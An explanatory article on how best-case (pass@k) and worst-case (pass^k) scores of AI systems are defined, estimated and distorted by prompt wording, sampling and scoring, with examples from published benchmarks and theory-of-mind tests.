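# Best-Case and Worst-Case Scores in AI Capability Evaluation

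## What are the best-case and the worst-case score of an AI system?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as programming exercises or requests from a simulated customer, and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Developers and governments use the results to compare systems and judge whether a system is useful or dangerous. The result is usually a single figure, for example "87% correct".

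Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, because they produce text by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution. Different wording, more time to reason, or access to a calculator can also change the outcome. A single figure is therefore not enough to describe a system's performance, and an evaluator who has seen a system both solve and fail the same task must decide how to count it. A *best-case score*, or ceiling, counts the task as solved, a *worst-case score*, or floor, counts it as failed, and an *average score* gives credit in proportion to the successes.

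### The table behind a headline score

Suppose an evaluator has 100 test items, words the instruction in 5 ways, runs each item 10 times under each wording, and repeats everything under 3 configurations. A *configuration* is everything about the set-up except the item: the model version, the prompt wording, the reasoning budget (how much the model may write for itself before it answers), the tools, and the sampling settings that control how random the output is. Wording is part of the configuration, but evaluators vary it so often that it is convenient to treat it separately. The result is a table of 15,000 passes and fails, and any headline score depends on the rule used to reduce that table to one number.

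Each item has 150 cells in this table. The best-case score is the share of items with a pass in at least one cell, and the worst-case score is the share with a pass in all 150. The average score is the share of all 15,000 cells that hold a pass. An evaluator can also add *variants*, changed versions of an item that should require the same ability, such as an arithmetic problem with new names and numbers. Variants add cells to each item, but the definitions stay the same.

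Each of these kinds of score describes a system in a particular set-up. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts prompt formats, inference settings and execution context as part of what an evaluation measures. This applies most strongly to agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the agent under test as the model and its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

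The table's axes also represent different problems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish consistency (whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs under identical conditions) from robustness (how well it copes when conditions change). A system is perfectly consistent but not at all robust if it gives the same right answer every time under one wording and the same wrong answer every time under another.

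Best-case and worst-case scores depend on how many runs and wordings the evaluator tries. Under the best-case rule, an extra run or wording can turn an unsolved item into a solved one, but never the reverse. More attempts can therefore only raise the best-case score, and they can only lower the worst-case score. For example, a blind guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten independent guesses is right 94% of the time.

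*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares set-ups for testing base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. In 80% of the pairs compared, taking the maximum score over several prompts separated results from chance more clearly than taking the mean. Part of that advantage came from the procedure, because the paper compared the best score from several prompts with the chance level for a single prompt. The mean was somewhat better at tracking steady progress during training.

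For this reason, some researchers use percentiles instead of the maximum and minimum. *ERGO* (2025), a study of multi-turn conversations, measures a model's "aptitude" on a task by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its "unreliability" by the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. With many runs, one lucky attempt affects the 90th percentile much less than the maximum. But *ERGO* used only three runs per instruction, so its 90th percentile is close to the maximum.

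### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Best-case and worst-case scores over repeated runs have standard names and formulas. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. They reported *pass@k*, a measure from earlier work on generating programs, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

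Pass@k suits programming because tests can identify the failures. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. Someone without the tests gets fewer correct answers. One version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to pick from 100 attempts, but 44.5% when the model's own probabilities were used instead.

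Pass@k makes little sense for customer service, because a customer whose refund goes wrong gains nothing from other runs in which it would have gone right. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. In this benchmark, agents handle retail and airline requests from customers played by a language model. The simulated customer has the same instructions in every run but phrases things differently, so pass^k on this benchmark measures a little robustness as well as consistency.

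If a system solves a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

With one attempt per item (k = 1), the best-case and worst-case scores both equal p, the chance of success on a single attempt, and averaging p over the items gives the average score. The two scores diverge quickly as k increases. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

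In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator runs the task n times, counts c successes, and has to estimate pass@k and pass^k from those two numbers. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The standard estimators, for any k up to n, are

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimates of pass@k and pass^k both use every possible group of k runs from the n that the evaluator recorded. If c of the n runs succeeded, C(n−c, k) groups contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, 70 of the 210 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains at least one success and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. The evaluator calculates both estimates for each item and then averages each over all items.

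When k equals n, there is only one group, so the estimators reduce to checking whether any run succeeded (the best case) and whether every run succeeded (the worst case). Setting k equal to n is a legitimate but noisy way to measure pass@k. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 attempts per problem and estimated pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Although pass^k is p^k and c/n estimates p, (c/n)^k is too high on average as an estimate of pass^k. In the example it gives 0.8^4, or 41%, while counting groups gives 33%. Suppose a system that succeeds half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, is run twice. It succeeds zero times with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and twice with probability 1/4. For these outcomes, (c/n)^2 is 0, 25% and 100%, with a weighted average of 37.5%. The group-counting formula gives 0, 0 and 100%, with a weighted average of 25%, the true value.

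Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the bias in two ways. First, the shortcut amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count more than once. Second, the curve of p^k bends upward, so an overestimate of p raises the score more than an equal underestimate lowers it. For k = 2, the average excess is exactly p(1 − p)/n. It shrinks as n grows, so an evaluator who uses the shortcut with fewer trials will, on average, report a higher pass^k for the same system. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives an underestimate on average, and Chen and colleagues warn that its results can seem better just because more samples were drawn.

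Some researchers know this and still use the shortcut. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each task of their Thinkingbox benchmark 20 times and plotted (c/n)^k, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. At k = 20, a task with 19 successes out of 20 gets 0 from the unbiased formula and 36% from the shortcut. The unbiased formula is correct on average over many evaluations, while the shortcut gives a smoother curve but overestimates on average. Running every model the same number of times makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the bias, which also depends on p.

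No formula can make up for too few runs. Twenty successes in twenty runs give an estimated pass^k of 100% for every k up to 20, yet a system with a true success rate of 95% would produce that record more than a third of the time. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task with no recorded successes gets an estimate of zero for every k, even though the true probability may not be zero.

The best configuration can also differ from one score to another. Temperature is the sampling setting that controls how varied a model's output is. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one of them has to work. A developer who reports each score at its best temperature is describing two different configurations.

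### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two hypothetical systems take a test of 100 items. System A has a 0.9 probability of solving each item on each run. System B always solves the same 90 items and never solves the other 10. Both have an average score of 90%.

| Attempts (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
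| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 34.9% | 90% | 90% |

System A leads on pass@4, 99.99% to 90%, while system B leads on pass^4, 90% to 65.6%. Both rankings are correct. A is the better choice for a buyer who can check answers and retry, and B is better for a buyer who needs the same job done correctly every time, at least for the 90 items it can do.

A single run of the test would not reveal the difference between the two systems. System B gets exactly 90 items right and System A gets about 90, give or take 3, so the evaluator sees roughly 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones in either case. Only repeated runs show whether a system fails the same items each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) criticizes much work on agents for reporting pass@1 as its only metric, too often from a single run. Such a report cannot distinguish A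 from B.

The example also shows why the order of calculation matters. Someone who knows only that B's average is 90% might calculate pass^4 as 0.9^4, or 65.6%, which is right for A but more than 24 points too low for B. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute pass@k and pass^k for each task first and then average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success rates vary with a factor shared by a set of trials (here, the item), pass^k is at least as large as the k-th power of the mean rate. The two are equal only when the rate doesn't vary, as with A. For pass@k the inequality is reversed, so calculating from the average overestimates the benefit of retries. It would give B 99.99% at k = 4, although B never solves the last ten items.

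The (c/n)^k shortcut also distorts this comparison, because it overestimates pass^4 for the erratic system, A, but not for the steady one, B. With ten runs per item, it would put A's pass^4 at about 70% on average. B's would stay at 90%, because B's success rate on each item is always exactly 0 or 1.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass^k a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. This is fair for a fixed configuration, since p^k is never larger than p, but pass^k does not bound performance when the conditions change. B's pass^10 of 90% comes from ten runs with one wording, and another wording might halve it.

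### Which comes first, the items or the wordings?

Suppose an AI system takes a ten-item test under two wordings of the instruction, P and Q. It solves items 1 to 5 under P and items 6 to 10 under Q. For simplicity, this example assumes that the system behaves the same way on every run.

| | Items 1–5 | Items 6–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording P | solved | failed | 50% |
| Wording Q | failed | solved | 50% |
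| Best case, item by item | solved | solved | 100% |
| Worst case, item by item | failed | failed | 0% |

An evaluator who scores each wording over all ten items and then takes the lowest score reports a worst case of 50%. The best case is also 50%, so the system appears unaffected by wording. An evaluator who takes the worst result for each item across wordings and then averages over the items reports a worst case of 0%. The best case calculated this way is 100%. All of these figures come from the same twenty cells, and both worst-case scores are correct, so a reported worst-case score is ambiguous unless the evaluator states the order of aggregation.

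The item-by-item worst case is never above the score of the worst single wording, because it takes the lowest result on each item, whichever wording produced it. Likewise, the item-by-item best case is never below the score of the best single wording. The average lies in between. The definitions given earlier are item-by-item, because the best case counts an item as solved if it passes at least once, and the worst case counts it only if it passes every time.

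Published work uses both orders. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) average over items first in *State of What Art?*. They collected paraphrases of each task's instruction, typically around 200, and measured a model's accuracy under each paraphrase on 100 items. Their maximum performance is the accuracy under the best paraphrase, and their average performance is the mean over all paraphrases. They also propose a combined score that multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and average. A model with 80% accuracy under its best paraphrase and 60% on average would get 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

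In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each user query. They took the lowest and highest scores across the original query and its paraphrases, then averaged the lowest scores and the highest scores separately over all queries. Each score is an estimated chance of beating a reference model's answer, not a pass or fail, so the lowest score replaces "fails at least once".

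The two orders suit different situations. Mizrahi and colleagues consider a developer who builds a model into a product with one fixed instruction. The developer can try many wordings and use the best one for every input. A fixed instruction cannot be P for the first five items and Q for the rest, so the product cannot reach the item-by-item best case of 100%. Cao and colleagues consider people who type their own requests. These users have no test set on which to tune a prompt, and the wording that works best for one request may not work best for another. If some of them write like P and others like Q, the item-by-item worst case of 0% is accurate, because every item can fail for some users.

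Chance affects the best-case and worst-case scores in either order. Suppose system A, which has a success rate of 0.9 on every item, is run once on each of eleven wordings that make no difference to it. Its item-by-item worst-case score is then 0.9^11, or 31%, and its best-case score is almost 100%. The gap looks like extreme sensitivity to wording, but it comes entirely from A's inconsistency between runs. Averaging over the 100 items first reduces the effect, though the worst of the eleven wordings would still score about 85%. To measure sensitivity to wording, an evaluator has to run each wording several times and compare success rates. For the best case, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend confirming the winning wording on fresh items, since the highest of some 200 accuracies is partly due to luck.

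### Elicitation, competence and the other "worst case"

*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get a system's best performance through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. A best-case score always depends on elicitation, because the score covers only the conditions that someone thought to try. How far elicitation may go depends partly on how "capable" is defined. Chen and colleagues call a model "capable" of a task if an evaluator can get the model to do it through prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used, or another technique that draws on the model's latent abilities without adding new ones. By that definition, a model can be capable of something it has never done in an ordinary run.

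Interpreting either score depends on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between performance and competence. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts it to machines. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and *competence* is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. Every score in a table of results measures performance, so inferring competence from a best-case or worst-case score requires a further argument about why the system succeeded or failed.

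The term "worst case" can be confusing because in work on AI safety it often means the most harmful outcome. El Filali and Bedar adopt a definition of evaluation as testing that gives early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability, and in such a test, success is bad news. Suppose the task is to break into a computer network, and a model succeeds on one attempt in ten. Its worst-case score on that task is 0% and its best-case score is 100%. A safety team would call the 100% the worst case because it is the system's best performance at a harmful task.

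The two meanings coincide when success is the safe behaviour. If the task is to refuse a request for help with the same break-in, the model passes the item under worst-case scoring only if it refuses under every wording. A single compliant answer fails the item and is also the harm that the safety team fears.

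## How far apart do the two scores lie?

Because further attempts can only raise the best-case score and lower the worst-case score, the distance between the two depends on how long the evaluator goes on testing. For an item that a system solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the expected gap after k attempts is

- gap(k) = pass@k − pass^k = 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k

With one attempt, the gap is zero. With two, it is 2p(1 − p), the probability that exactly one succeeds. The table covers two systems, one with a success rate of 0.9 on every item and one with 0.99.

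| Attempts (k) | pass^k at 0.9 | Gap at 0.9 | pass^k at 0.99 | Gap at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 points | 99% | 0 points |
| 4 | 66% | 34 points | 96% | 4 points |
| 16 | 19% | 81 points | 85% | 15 points |

Both systems have a pass@4 of almost 100%, so from the second row on, nearly all of the gap's growth comes from the fall in the worst-case score. That score halves about every 6.6 attempts at a success rate of 0.9, and about every 69 at 0.99. A higher success rate slows the fall but doesn't stop it. As k increases, the gap approaches the share of items that the system sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A model that samples its answers has some chance of solving and some chance of failing almost every item, so with enough attempts the gap could in principle come close to 100 points.

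Best-case or worst-case scores are not comparable if they come from different numbers of attempts. One laboratory could report a worst-case score of 66% and another 19% for the same system, only because the first made four attempts per item and the second made sixteen. The second laboratory can use the group-counting formula to estimate pass^4 from its sixteen attempts, but the first cannot estimate pass^16 from four without assuming something about how success rates vary from item to item.

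### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct recent measurement of both scores comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of tasks that most people find easy. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants.

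In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. The worst-case score, family pass^4, gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The best-case score, family pass@4, gives credit for success within four attempts.

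The top five models answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five have a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averages 85.8% and ranges from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models reaches 18.6%, although its family pass@4 is just under 99%. These models differ by more than 70 points in the worst case but hardly at all in the best case. Small differences in the worst-case score still mean little, because with 136 families, a score near 86% has a sampling margin of about 6 points either way.

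The 14-point gap on these easy questions is much smaller than independent errors would have produced. If a model had the same 96% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, it would be right on all sixteen attempts only 52% of the time (0.96^16). At 98%, the figure would be 72%. All five leaders do better than that. Astra answers 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, its floor would be 70%, but its actual floor is 92.4%.

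This is because the wrong answers fall on few items. Astra gets 2.2% of its answers wrong, and all of those errors are in the 7.6% of families, about ten of the 136, where it makes at least one mistake in sixteen attempts. Within those families it therefore gets about 29% of its answers wrong, or between four and five out of sixteen. That is roughly the result if one of a family's four prompts nearly always fails, or if all four fail about a quarter of the time. Either way, Astra resembles the steady system B of the earlier example much more than the erratic system A.

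The errors also cluster by type. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal's breakdown of these includes mistakes about positions, directions or paths in an image (31% of all errors) and miscounted objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. Thinking longer does little to help a model that misreads a picture the same way each time.

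Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that lowers the floor by construction. They started from failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new seed questions of the same kinds. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure on the question would look absurd.

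The 85.8% figure thus describes tasks of a kind that some model had recently got wrong, so it does not estimate how often leading models can handle simple everyday tasks without error. A random sample of simple tasks would give a higher floor, though it is hard to say how much higher. The filter is not very strict, since a question that every panel model answers correctly 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in twenty attempts. The top models in November were also newer than the five on the panel, so the filter did not select for their mistakes.

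People also get some of the questions wrong. For each seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

### What a change of wording does

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* change objects and layouts as well as words. Earlier studies kept the task fixed and changed only how it was asked. The models they tested are much weaker than today's, so the sizes of the gaps are mostly of historical interest, but the studies show what such a gap can consist of.

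Cao and colleagues used eleven wordings of each query, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. A score of 50% therefore means that a model is as good as GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Worst wording | Average | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |

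Llama-2-70B-chat looks slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo if each query gets its best wording, and very weak if each gets its worst. Larger models had higher average scores, but their scores did not vary less across wordings. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, the average rose by almost ten points, and the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.3 to 15.6 points.

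As with system A and its eleven wordings, part of these gaps may be luck. A model that won 29% of its comparisons at random, whatever the query and the wording, would have a worst score of nearly 0% and a best score of 98% over eleven tries. This comparison is rough because the real scores are not simple wins and losses. Still, a gap of 45 points over eleven tries is not by itself evidence that the wording affected the scores.

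Cao and colleagues then asked whether the models do badly on the same wordings. They ranked the wordings of each query by each model's score and used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure how well the rankings agreed. Over all seven models W averaged 0.238, which they read as weak agreement. But that is only a little more agreement than random rankings would show. Random rankings from m models give a W of 1/m on average, or 0.143 for seven. The three Llama-2 models (0.443, against 0.333 by chance) and the two Gemma models (0.548, against 0.5) were also only a little above chance.

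The two Gemma models shared their single worst wording on 13% of queries, close to the 9% expected if each model's worst wording were picked at random from the eleven. Cao and colleagues also tried to predict a model's worst wording from its internal states and from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, but neither method worked.

This has two possible explanations. Each model may have its own weak spots, in which case evaluators can't rely on a standard list of bad wordings and have to search for each model's worst-case score separately. Or the "worst" wording may often be the one that happened to get an unlucky answer, in which case there is no stable worst wording to find. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to ask the same question in the same words many times.

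*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, asking each question 100 times under each of several prompts. One prompt said "please" and another gave an order. On some questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points between these two prompts, in either direction. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points. A 60-point difference is therefore too large to be due to chance, even as the largest of many, so wording does affect accuracy on single questions.

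Over the whole test, however, the differences cancelled out, and the polite and commanding prompts had about the same accuracy. This is a milder, real-data version of the earlier example with wordings P and Q.

Whether a model "can" solve a question also depended on how many of the 100 runs it had to get right. Meincke and colleagues applied three thresholds, which required correct answers in all 100 runs, in enough runs to allow only about as many errors as a person would make, or in a bare majority. Both models did clearly better than chance under the majority rule but no better than chance in most conditions under the strictest one. This happened even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make the output as predictable as possible.

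Under the strictest rule, the 25% expected from chance on a four-option question is a fair benchmark only for a guesser who gives the same answer every time a question is repeated. Someone who makes a new guess each time would get practically no question right 100 times in a row.

Thresholds have one advantage over a true worst-case score: their results stabilize as the number of runs grows. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time will almost certainly pass a majority threshold, whether the evaluator makes 100 runs or 1,000. Its chance of passing the all-runs rule is about 1 in 38,000 after 100 runs and keeps shrinking with more. Evaluators can therefore compare majority-threshold results from two studies with different numbers of runs, provided both have enough of them.

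### When a change of prompt changes the ranking

If a change of prompt moved every model up or down together, the gap would matter little for comparisons. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens, using five classic psychology experiments on memory and executive function, the abilities used to direct attention and switch between tasks. In the flanker task, for example, the participant must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

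The researchers tested six open models on each task with 30 prompts, which combined three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. They then measured how often a model that lost to another by at least a given margin under one prompt won by at least that margin under a different prompt. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a margin of ten points, the probability of such a reversal was 0.16, or about one in six.

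Part of this may again be chance. The flanker task had only 32 strings, so a ten-point lead amounts to four strings. On card sorting, the two models averaged 44% and 43%, and rankings this close are the easiest to reverse. The spread also depended on difficulty. Accuracy varied widely between prompts on the card and flanker tasks, which were hard for the models, but hardly varied on repeating a list of digits, which every model did almost perfectly.

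Larger tests produce smaller swings, but even these can change a purchasing decision. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, tested nine open models on two multiple-choice tests and one set of mathematics problems. It used ten prompts, different orders of the answer options, and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the sampling). Changing the prompt moved accuracy on the harder multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model.

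The choice of score affects the comparison between two of the models tested, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama-3 70B. On AGIEval, a set of questions from human examinations, their best results were almost tied at 71.1% and 72.4%, although the Yi model is half the size. Their worst results were 60.6% and 68.8%. The smaller model might well be the better choice for a developer who can fix the prompt in advance, but not for one who has no control over it.

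The order of the options had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B's lead over Llama-3.1 70B could be as small as one point (70.5% to 69.5%) or as large as twelve (75% to 63%). Nalbandyan and colleagues got these figures by moving all the correct answers to the same letter, first A, then B, and so on. This is a harsher test than ordinary shuffling, which largely averages out a preference for one letter.

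All these ranges compare whole-test accuracies, so they understate how much changes from question to question. When Nalbandyan and colleagues changed only the random seed, accuracy barely changed for most models. Yet Llama-3.1 405B gave the same answer under all five seeds on only 73.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so on only 37.9%. Some answers changed from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect the score. Among the rest, about as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

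### How much of the spread comes from the measuring?

A low worst-case score may come from flaws in the test rather than the model. An automatic scorer can reject a correct answer because of its format, the answer key can be wrong, and a paraphrase can change the question. Each of these turns a success into a failure on some attempts, which is enough to lower a worst-case score.

#### Rigid scoring

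In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case that rigid scoring is to blame. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and scored each model in two ways. The first used the usual automatic rules. For multiple-choice questions, such a rule counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer, without reading anything the model writes. The second gave the model's written answer and the correct answer to another language model, which judged whether they meant the same thing.

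The difference was large for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the automatic rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would also give 25%, which suggests that under some templates the rule captured almost none of the model's ability. With the judge, the same model averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

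Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.30 under the automatic rule to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, the paper mainly compares 0.15 under the automatic rule to 0.90 with the judge, but the second figure includes three commercial models that the first leaves out, and adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable. For the same four open models, the correlation rose to only 0.50 with the judge, so their order still varied considerably between templates.

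Scorers other than language models can also give stable results. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. Its results were as stable as those of a language model judge. Stability depended on whether the scorer could recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Format may also explain one of the Wharton results. Meincke and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the instruction on how to format the answer. The model may have reasoned worse, or its answers may only have become harder to extract.

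#### Scoring errors and wrong answer keys

Scoring errors that are too rare to matter for an average can seriously distort the best-case and worst-case scores. If a scorer wrongly rejects one correct answer in 100, at random, a perfect system still averages 99%, but its worst-case score over sixteen attempts falls to 85%, about the level of the leading models on *Humanity's First Exam*. If the scorer instead wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100, a system that can't do the task at all gets a best-case score of 15% over sixteen attempts.

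If an item's answer key is wrong, a system that always gives the correct answer fails the item on every attempt, which lowers its best-case and worst-case scores equally. A less consistent system will sometimes match the wrong key by accident. It then loses the item only in its worst-case score, so the error widens the gap between the two scores. Either way, if 3% of the keys are wrong, no system that answers correctly can have a worst-case score above 97%.

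Errors of this kind would cluster in a few items, as the failures on *Humanity's First Exam* do. The human check reduces the risk of such errors there, because at least three of four raters had to give the official answer to each seed question.

#### Paraphrases that change the question

Changes of meaning are harder to rule out. *State of What Art?* and the study by Cao and colleagues both use paraphrases written with help from language models. Cao and colleagues had people review and correct all of theirs. If a paraphrase had still damaged the question, most models should have done badly on it, and the models' rankings of the paraphrases would have agreed much more than they did. Broken paraphrases can therefore explain only a small part of the spread in their study.

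One prompt in the NVIDIA study did hurt every model. It told the model to reply with only a single letter and then to conclude with a full sentence that contained the letter. A likely cause is that a model trying to obey the first half of the instruction cannot reason before it answers. Nalbandyan and colleagues had not designed the prompt to be difficult, and they call its effect a curious phenomenon. They left the prompt out of their further analysis to avoid exaggerating the spread. That was reasonable for a study of typical variation, but it also shows how much a worst-case score can depend on whether a study includes one prompt.

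Rewording questions can also lower the average score, which luck and the selection of extremes would not do. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points. The paper attributes much of this drop to leaked questions, which had appeared in the models' training data in their original wording. It found signs of leakage in 13.8% of the questions.

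Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each. The paper lists both among the most heavily leaked subjects. In both, a small change in phrasing can also change the right answer, so some of the fall may come from reworded questions for which the official answer was no longer correct. If leakage is the main cause, the original wording gives a best-case score mainly because the model had already seen the questions, and the average over fresh wordings better measures what the model knows.

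#### What remains under better scoring

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score the answers, and that the models themselves are steadier than earlier studies suggested. To check the judge, they had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, then counted the questions on which the verdict never changed. The model got each of the remaining questions right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other. These questions count as solved in the best case and unsolved in the worst, so their share of the total is the gap between the two scores.

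| Benchmark | Same verdict under all 12 templates | Gap between best and worst case |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% | 12 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% | 14 points |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% | 20 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68% | 32 points |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% | 34 points |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 52% | 48 points |
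| All six | 73% | 27 points |

Even with human graders, the two scores still differ by 27 points over twelve templates. The results for individual benchmarks are imprecise because each has only 50 questions, and the 48-point gap for GPQA Diamond could easily be 35 or 60. The overall figure is based on 300 questions and has a margin of error of about 5 points. Random sampling contributes little to the gap, because Hua and colleagues had the models pick the most probable next token at every step. It may contribute something, since GPT-4o's answers varied at temperature zero in the Wharton tests.

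Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how a paper can report great stability and still contain a gap of this size. The model's accuracy differed by only about half a point from one template to the next, yet it got 14% of the sampled questions right with some of the twelve templates and wrong with others. Better scoring removed nearly all the variation in the model's total score, but the model still did not solve the same questions each time.

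## When does a failure show that an ability is missing?

When a system solves a question under one template but fails it under another, it may have the ability being tested, but something kept the system from using it. It may also lack the ability and have succeeded by narrower means, such as recalling similar questions from its training data. Researchers have debated this most fully about *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, even when their beliefs are false.

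### Kosinski's result and Ullman's alterations

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested language models with two kinds of story that psychologists use with children. In the "unexpected contents" task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so she should believe it holds chocolate. In the "unexpected transfer" task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and Mark moves the cat to a box. John should still think the cat is in the basket.

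GPT-3.5, the best of the models tested, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "basket" 98%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy on Kosinski's false-belief tasks was 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old child. Kosinski reasoned that either these models have a theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have relied on for decades don't measure it, and he accepted the first option.

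Ullman (2023) rejected both in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He kept the stories but changed details so that the character would no longer hold the false belief. One version said, "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside." GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what Sam believed was in the bag. In another version, which said "Sam cannot read", the probability was 98%. The model failed on all eight alterations.

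| Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes him | chocolate | 97% |
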